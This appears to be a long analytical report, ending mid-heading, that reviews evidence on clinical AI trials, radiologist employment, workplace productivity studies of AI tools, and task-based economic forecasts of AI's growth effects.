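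Trials like MASAI can't detect a loss of skill that appears only when the software is switched off. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced detection software, counting only the 1,443 colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

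The study was not randomised and covered only a few months, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the fall is real, it matters most to centres that use the software only some of the time. If a centre gained 14 points with the software on, as in the trial with 685 patients, and lost 6 points with it off, it would need to use the software in about 30% of its colonoscopies to break even. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different hospitals.

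### Systems that failed in use

The Epic sepsis tool was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers checked its performance across 38,455 hospital stays. Its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and its specificity was 83%. Because only about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, even that specificity produced far more false alarms than correct ones. Among 1,000 patients, the tool would catch 22 cases, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms, so only 12% of its alerts were right. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't notice this error rate, because measuring it requires counting results across thousands of patients.

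A different sepsis system had better results. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported that patients at five American hospitals were less likely to die if a doctor confirmed the system's alert within three hours. Patients were not randomly assigned, however, and wards that respond quickly to alerts may also provide better care in other ways.

A system can also do its assigned task accurately when the task is wrong. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 49,618 people to examine a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of patients selected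 for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Language models as advisers to doctors

Image-reading software usually marks a spot on the image that the doctor can re-examine. A language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, and checking it may take as much thought as working out the answer from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why trials of the two have had different results, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

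The best-known trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Ethan Goh and colleagues. They gave 50 physicians up to six difficult written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

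The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that was much better than they were at the task. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression. Goh and colleagues later ran a trial with 92 physicians on decisions about treatment rather than diagnosis, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. So language models can help doctors, but the benefit depends on the task and how doctors use them. GPT-4 is now more than three years old. Better models score higher on their own, but it is much less clear that people use them more effectively.

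### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used patients instead of written cases. It took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, owned by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' records software with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checked officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. It cost about four US cents per patient.

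Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients joined the trial. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days later. A panel of family doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, decided whether each patient's treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it, a rate about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour. When an event is this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates, so the adjusted result means about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

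The likely reason is that the two groups saw their patients in different places. The researchers randomly assigned officers, not patients, and with only 103 officers the groups ended up unevenly spread across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 patients in the trial and those without it saw 24. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this imbalance can reverse a result.

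| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with milder cases | 8 of 800 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B, with more serious cases | 8 of 200 (4%) | 18 of 600 (3%) |
| Both clinics | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the group with the tool has a higher failure rate overall because more of its patients went to the clinic with the serious cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment compares officers within the same clinic, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect here.

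The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have cut failures by almost half or slightly increased them. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which would be a very large effect for advisory software. There were 14 hospital admissions and deaths with the tool and 17 without, and they estimate that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

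The tool clearly improved the officers' notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the officers could copy the tool's text into their notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care. Most measures of the care they gave, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure, showed no clear change. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which was more than the model cost to run.

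The officers often relied on the tool too little. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the tool's advice appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. Making the tool more persuasive might therefore help more than improving its advice. The clinics also already had regular audits, so they may have had less room for improvement than poorer public clinics.

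### Chatbots that interview patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks to the patient directly. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it at a clinic in Boston with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments. Each patient had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before the visit, and the clinic's doctor could then read the transcript. Another doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if it became dangerous, but never needed to. With only 100 chats, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as 3%. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version published in *The Lancet*, the researchers noted one false statement by AMIE and gave patients clinical clarification in five cases.

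AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases the researchers could analyse, and its top choice was right in 55. Doctors who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners, but they rated the clinic's plans as more practical and better value for money.

Three features of the study make AMIE look more accurate or safer than it is. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and patients had to be comfortable using a computer. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement without a confirming test, and the clinician may have read AMIE's list before making it. AMIE was somewhat less accurate in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE made anyone better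 off.

The cost of AI's plans is a wider problem. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a study in which researchers gave 200 stored clinical notes to 20 language models and priced the care they recommended. The models' plans averaged $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans, mostly because the models ordered more tests. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out, so some of the extra care was justified. But the physicians had seen the patients and may have had reasons for their choices that they did not write down.

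Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China, where patients often go straight to a specialist without a referral. PreA asked patients about their symptoms and gave the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Patients who used PreA found communication easier, and specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 out of 5 with PreA and 1.73 without it.

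The reduction in consultation time is the most reliable of these results because it comes from hospital records instead of opinions. Basu (2026) observes in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* that the specialists could easily tell which reports came from PreA, since the comparison report gave only the patient's age and sex. Almost any proper report would have scored better than the comparison report.

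Basu also points out that some of the work has moved to the patient. Patients spent an average of 3.5 minutes with PreA, so their total time rose from 4.4 minutes to about 6.7. The specialist saved about 1.1 minutes, including the extra time spent reading the report. That could be worthwhile in a crowded hospital, where patients wait far longer than either conversation takes. But the trial did not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis or recovered sooner, so it is unclear whether shorter consultations are better for them.

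### Why most published trials are positive

In 2024 Ryan Han and colleagues reviewed 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and 81% of the trials had a positive main result. This is much weaker evidence that clinical AI helps patients than it sounds, because the main result in most of the trials was a measure of detection or diagnostic performance, such as the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma. Basu notes that 69% of the trials evaluated systems that read images, and that 63% took place at a single site, where the staff may be unusually keen on the software or skilled with it.

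A trial can also count as positive without showing that AI improved its main outcome. MASAI's main result was positive because the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, but they did not show that AI reduced them. Counting positive trials also ignores the size of the benefits and gives small trials the same weight as large ones.

Some negative trials probably never appear in print. Suppose researchers run 100 trials and half of them succeed. If journals publish all the successes and only a quarter of the rest, about 80% of the published trials will be positive. Nobody knows the real proportion for clinical AI, but a true success rate of one in two could produce a figure like Han's. Trials can also miss harms because, as Sánchez points out, researchers usually make them large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm.

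A few trials have measured the most important outcomes, including death. In 2024 Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues published a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software analyzed patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients whose doctors received the warnings had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The death rate was 17% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 30%. The result needs repeating elsewhere because the lower end of that interval is so close to zero. But death is one of the most objective outcomes a trial can measure, and the software had a narrow use. It identified patients who needed attention soon, and doctors already knew how to treat them.

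## What has AI changed in jobs and productivity so far?

Radiology is the best-known case of someone using AI's test results to make a dated forecast about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. In the fuller version quoted by Inside Story, he said it might take ten and that there were already plenty of radiologists. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished around 2022. Hinton's ten-year deadline passed in late 2026.

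### Radiologists ten years on

The United States has more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives 38,306 in practice in 2022, 12% more than in 2010. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The counts cover different years and probably come from different records, but both show growth. The population grew too, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

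Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a slightly older figure of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real gain was closer to 10%. Case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days.

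Radiologists have used AI. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with American regulatory approval are for radiology. According to The Decoder, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models in its radiology department, and over the same years its number of radiologists grew from about 260 to more than 400.

Radiologists remain in demand partly because, besides reading scans, they supervise examinations, advise other doctors and sometimes carry out procedures. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, estimates that performing and interpreting scans takes 66.7% of their time. If AI halved the time this work takes, it would free 18% of a radiologist's hours on the first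 estimate and 33% on the second. But the 66.7% figure includes hands-on procedures, which image software can't speed up as much, and is partly based on a study of a single trainee in brain imaging. Radiologists who work remotely and read scans all day, however, have more to lose than either average suggests.

Most of the software is also narrow. A typical model detects one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need to switch between dozens of models to cover a day's work. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's images.

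Payment and insurance rules would limit the use of even a perfect model. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A hospital that replaced its radiologists could therefore lose both its income from the scans and its malpractice coverage for the diagnoses.

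Demand for scans also grew, because Americans are older and more of them have health insurance. Cheaper and faster scanning may have increased demand further. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Across the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors who could get a result in a day and a half instead of three days ordered more scans. Economists use the term Jevons paradox for the way that making something cheaper to use can increase the total amount people use.

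Hinton revised his 2016 forecast about radiologists when a reporter asked him about it for *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025). According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together.

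He was partly right about image analysis. Within five years, neural networks had outscored radiologists on stored mammograms, and software later cut the reading work in the Swedish screening trial. But neural networks have not outperformed radiologists across the full range of scans in ordinary hospitals. His separate mistake about employment was to assume that better image reading would reduce the need for radiologists and that there were already enough of them. To predict employment correctly, he would have had to study insurance rules and the demand for scans, subjects on which a computer scientist has no special knowledge.

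The direction could still turn out as he expects. Langlotz estimated that 15 uses of AI in radiology could together cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14 to 49%. The biggest savings would come from drafting reports and from having software clear normal X-rays and mammograms without a human reader. He thinks growth in scanning will more than offset this, but offsetting a 33% cut would require about 50% more scans in five years. Volumes of CT and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, and at that pace they would grow by about 41% in five years. If all scanning grew only as fast as case loads did after 2018, total hours would fall by about a fifth. Langlotz's conclusion is more plausible if hospitals adopt the tools slowly, which he also expects.

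Radiology is a good warning against inferring job losses from AI test scores, but it's an unusually protected profession. Mousa contrasts it with content moderation, where no law requires a licensed person to sign each decision. Machines now make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

### Experiments with people at work

Customer support and programming also lack a signature rule, and researchers have measured both closely. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a business software company. An AI assistant suggested replies during each conversation, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet.

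Customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour. Novices gained 34%, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), while the most skilled agents gained little. A review, *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), reports that customers were also more positive and fewer agents quit. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which covers a later experiment at Alibaba, suggests a likely explanation, which is that the assistant spread the best agents' ways of working to everyone else. If so, much of the gain comes from less skilled agents catching up. A better model might also help the best agents, but this study can't show that.

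The most repeated figure for programming is a 55% cut in the time a task takes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, traces it to a single exercise in which GitHub researchers timed 95 programmers building a simple web server, some using GitHub's Copilot assistant. A larger field experiment at three organisations found that programmers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks.

By contrast, a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed down programmers who knew their code well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly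 assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Beforehand, the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%. The programmers could choose not to use AI on any task, so they apparently used it even when it slowed them down. Sixteen people are too few to represent programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading the result that way. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is the more useful finding, because many claims about AI at work rely on people's own estimates of how much time it saves them.

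The tools soon improved. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, started in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had been in the first study, and this time they took 18% less time with AI. The new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

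METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip meant doing them without AI. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. If AI cuts the time by 80% on three of them and by 5% on the other seven, the total falls from 20 hours to 14.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the programmer submits only those seven, the experiment will show a saving of 5%.

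The selection problem gets worse as the tools improve, so randomised trials of this design may become least informative when the effect is largest. Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the gap between perceived and actual productivity. In a separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on which of three versions of the question was used. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

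### Why firms gain less than tasks

AI can speed up a task by more than it raises the value of the work, which is one reason gains in firms' accounts are smaller than gains on individual tasks. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken days, so the speed-up is huge, but the researcher wouldn't have bothered to make it without AI, which suggests it was worth less than days of work.

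The gain shrinks further when workers spend part of their time on tasks that AI doesn't speed up. If a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the week's work gets 17% shorter, provided that checking the code takes no longer than before. The firm then has to find a use for the saved time. If a support centre's agents resolve 14% more problems an hour but customers have no more problems than before, the firm can cut agents' hours by about 12% or use that time for other work that somebody will pay for. If it does neither, the agents have a calmer day and the firm's output stays the same.

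Microsoft gave its engineers two AI agents that write and run code from typed instructions. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracked tens of thousands of these engineers from January to April 2026 and estimates that those who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the shared code. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the estimate covers only the extra gain from the agents. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the value they deliver. One large improvement may arrive as a single pull request or as ten.

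Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tested whether better models help programmers get more done. In June 2026 an American export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard programming test. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 programmers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from a 1.4-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase.

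I don't think this shows that the better model was no more useful. Programmers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of about 2,000, they had merged 95% themselves, usually within half an hour, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. The study also compared two strong models rather than AI with no AI. Hua's check on quantity is more informative. After five or six other model upgrades, programmers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. That rules out a large jump in the number of finished changes, but not a shift to harder ones.

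In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants. A typical study used about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple general statement.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and matched their answers to government records of their earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and users reported saving only about 3% of their working hours on average. The researchers then compared how earnings and hours changed for users and non-users.

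Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out changes larger than 2% after two years, even among heavy users and workers who reported large gains. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they report that new AI-related tasks are widespread and again found no effect across whole workplaces.

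This is strong evidence that chatbots had not disrupted Danish pay or employment by about the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about productivity, which the records don't measure. If users save 3% of their time, an effect on earnings of less than 2% is not surprising, since firms rarely pass all of a gain to workers at once. Workers may have spent the saved time on better work, new tasks or longer breaks. The surveys also predate the coding agents that Microsoft's engineers used.

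### What the national figures show

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth was at the low end of the range for the previous two years but faster than in the 2010s. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives average growth of 1.0% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 1.9% from 2020 to 2025. However, the improvement began well before most firms used AI, and Morningstar suggests that a shortage of workers pushed companies to invest in labour-saving equipment.

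AI has also added to GDP through the building of data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that this construction had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the extra spending by people whose shares have risen. Morningstar estimates a larger effect, 0.4 percentage points of growth in 2025 alone, partly because it counts spending on AI services as investment. Economists at Goldman Sachs had argued that imported equipment cancelled out the whole contribution that year.

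All of these estimates measure spending on AI, not what firms gain from using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey of companies, 37% reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before. The two surveys ask different kinds of firms different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that AI use has spread faster than the profits from it.

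AI could have raised productivity so far by too little to see in national figures. If firms that use AI employ a quarter of all workers, and each of those workers produces 3% more per hour, in line with the time savings that Danish users reported, national output per hour would rise by about 0.75%. Over three years, that is a quarter of a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often moves by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI. The true share of workers is probably higher, because big firms adopt AI more often than small ones, but doubling it would still leave the effect hard to see.

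The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed American payroll records. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This pattern is consistent with AI doing the routine work that firms used to give to beginners.

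The comparison accounts for troubles that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in sales, but it can't fully account for other reasons to stop hiring junior programmers in particular. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as the decline began and before chatbots could do much of a programmer's job. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect on early-career jobs in Denmark. Both findings could be correct, because Denmark and the United States differ in how easily firms can change their staff and in how many technology companies they have.

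### Why gains might arrive late

Some economists think large gains are coming but national statistics don't show the early stages. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to retrain people, redesign jobs and rewrite its software. This work is an investment, but accountants mostly don't record it as one, so measured productivity first dips and later rises, like the letter J.

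Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. In the first year of using AI, five of them stop making goods and redesign the work around it. Output falls to $9.5 million for the same number of hours, so measured productivity drops by 5%, although the five employees have made something useful. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new methods raise output to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%, but the true improvement over the original level is 10%. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the first year and overstate it in the second.

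Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculate that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. But hidden investment lowers the measured growth rate of productivity only while it is increasing. If firms spend a steady 1% of all working hours on reorganisation, measured output per hour is about 1% too low every year, but its growth rate is correct. To hide a full percentage point of growth each year, the share would have to rise by about one point each year. In the United States, that would mean adding the work of more than 1.5 million full-time people annually, which would probably be hard to overlook.

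Electricity is the usual precedent. Baily and colleagues describe how factories had used belts to carry power from a central steam engine to each machine. Replacing the belts with a generator, wires and electric motors saved some energy. The larger benefit was that owners could lay out the whole factory to suit the flow of work instead of arranging machines around the engine, but they first had to work out how and be ready to build new factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David showed how long that took. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

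A firm can start using AI in an afternoon without building a new factory, so the lag before productivity rises could be much shorter, but it probably depends on how much else has to change. Vancouver General's radiologists became far more productive within a year of going digital because the new images fitted into the job they already did. Letting software sign off scans would require new laws, new insurance contracts and a different job for radiologists, and those changes haven't happened in ten years.

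The electricity precedent also relies on hindsight, since people remember electricity because it succeeded. A technology that never delivered much would also have had flat figures in its early years.

### Telling "not yet" from "not much"

If the J-curve explains the small gains so far, firms should be putting a great deal of staff time into retraining and redesigning work, and that time should be rising. Statistical agencies could measure this in the surveys that already ask whether firms use AI. If most firms have only bought subscriptions, there is little hidden investment that could raise productivity later.

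Firms that reorganised first should also pull ahead first. Researchers could compare output per hour at early and late adopters that looked alike before 2023, and see whether the gap widens in years three to five. Humlum and Vestergaard's null result includes early adopters and workplaces that invested heavily, which counts against a quick payoff, but two years is too short to test for a slow one. The comparison would be more convincing if companies introduced AI to their divisions in random order and measured sales, costs and customers instead of pull requests.

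National data are more informative when researchers split them by industry. If AI is behind an acceleration, productivity should rise most in computing and publishing, where most firms already use it, and least where few do. An even rise across the economy would suggest another cause. In McKinsey's survey, the most useful figure to track is the share of companies reporting a profit effect among those that have used AI for several years. If that share stays flat as these companies use AI more extensively, it becomes more likely that AI has changed little.

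People who rely on the J-curve should say when they expect the payoff, because otherwise no number of disappointing years could count against their argument. Electricity's payoff came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, and a similar lag would put the payoff from ChatGPT's generation of AI in the 2060s. In that case, AI could still be as important as electricity, but forecasts of 10% growth within the next decade would be wrong.

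## How do economists turn task results into growth forecasts, and why do they disagree so much?

National statistics can't yet show how much AI will add to output, so economists also build forecasts from its effects on single tasks. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) compared recent forecasts of the extra growth in labour productivity over the next decade and found that they ranged from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year. Several of the forecasters put different numbers into the same short formula.

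### The task-based formula

The best-known version is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*:

TFP gain = E × W × C × L

E is the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks, meaning tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. W is the share of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost. C is the average saving on labour costs when firms use AI. L is labour's share of the value of the work, which matters because the formula counts savings on wages, not on buildings or machines.

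Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services. In Acemoglu's forecast, tasks exposed to AI account for $20 of that, and AI is worth using for 23% of the $20, or $4.60. Wages make up 53.5% of the $4.60, or $2.46, and AI cuts them by 27%, which saves $0.66. The freed workers can make other things, so output rises by about 0.66%. If firms then invest enough for capital to grow as fast as output, and capital earns 40% of income, GDP rises by 0.66 / 0.6, or 1.1%.

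Economists use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 to estimate how cost savings affect national output. A small fall in the cost of a task raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the percentage fall times the task's share of GDP. A 10% saving on work that accounts for 2% of GDP raises TFP by 0.2%, whether the work is welding or bookkeeping. Economists don't have to trace where the freed workers go, because in an efficient economy an extra worker is worth about the same everywhere, so moving workers between jobs adds almost nothing to the original saving.

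### Ten times the answer from the same formula

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses its own numbers in Acemoglu's formula and gets 6.8% over ten years. Korinek and colleagues used a closely related formula for their three scenarios. The table is based on MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which lists the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
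|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks (E) | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share worth automating, or actually done with AI (W) | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving (C) | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share (L) | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

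Korinek and colleagues express cost savings as natural logarithms, so 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 mean that costs fall by 26%, 36% and 55%.

The exposed share accounts for the largest part of the gap between Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel. Changing it from 20% to 60% raises Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to 2.0%. Changing W as well raises the result to 4.3%, and then changing C raises it to 6.4%. The small remaining difference comes from labour's share, which isn't a real disagreement, because Aghion and Bunel say they took their 57% from Acemoglu.

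Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a language model could make much faster. Aghion and Bunel use an estimate for the United States by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who instead started from the abilities that jobs require. Another team that rated tasks put exposure at 18.5% for rich countries, so the method seems to matter more than who applies it. Both approaches estimate only what AI might affect. Pizzinelli's figure is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is similar.

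The 23% comes from a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. At current costs, it was worth using in only 23% of the tasks it could do at American firms. Aghion and Bunel object that this figure doesn't allow for AI getting cheaper over ten years. The share rises to about 50% if the cost falls by 22% a year, as the cost of computing recently had, and to about 80% if it halves every year. They are surely right that the share will rise, but nobody has a comparable figure for language models.

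The two forecasts base their cost savings on the same few experiments. Acemoglu averages the 40% gain from a study of writing tasks and the 14% gain from the study of customer support agents to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel also use the writing study, but they take the 25% gain that the support agents reached after some months and add the 56% gain from GitHub's programming exercise, which Acemoglu considers too narrow. Their average is 40%. Treating the support agents' gain as a cost saving slightly overstates the saving, since an agent who solves 25% more problems an hour spends 20% less time on each.

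The choice of experiments has a limited effect on the forecast. In the $100 economy, wages for the work that AI takes on come to $2.46. Even if AI did all of that work for nothing, Acemoglu's other numbers would limit the gain to about 2.5%. An economist who forecasts a large effect has to believe that AI will take on a much larger share of the economy's work.

Aghion and Bunel get Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year when they use the lowest value they consider reasonable for every input to the formula, and 1.24 when they use the highest. They also made an estimate without the formula, based on past technologies. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s and early 1930s, which they credit to electricity. American growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% when firms adopted computers and the internet. A similar increase from AI would add 0.8 to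 1.3 points a year. But this assumes that AI will raise growth as much as those technologies did, which is part of what they are trying to forecast.

### The three scenarios for 2030

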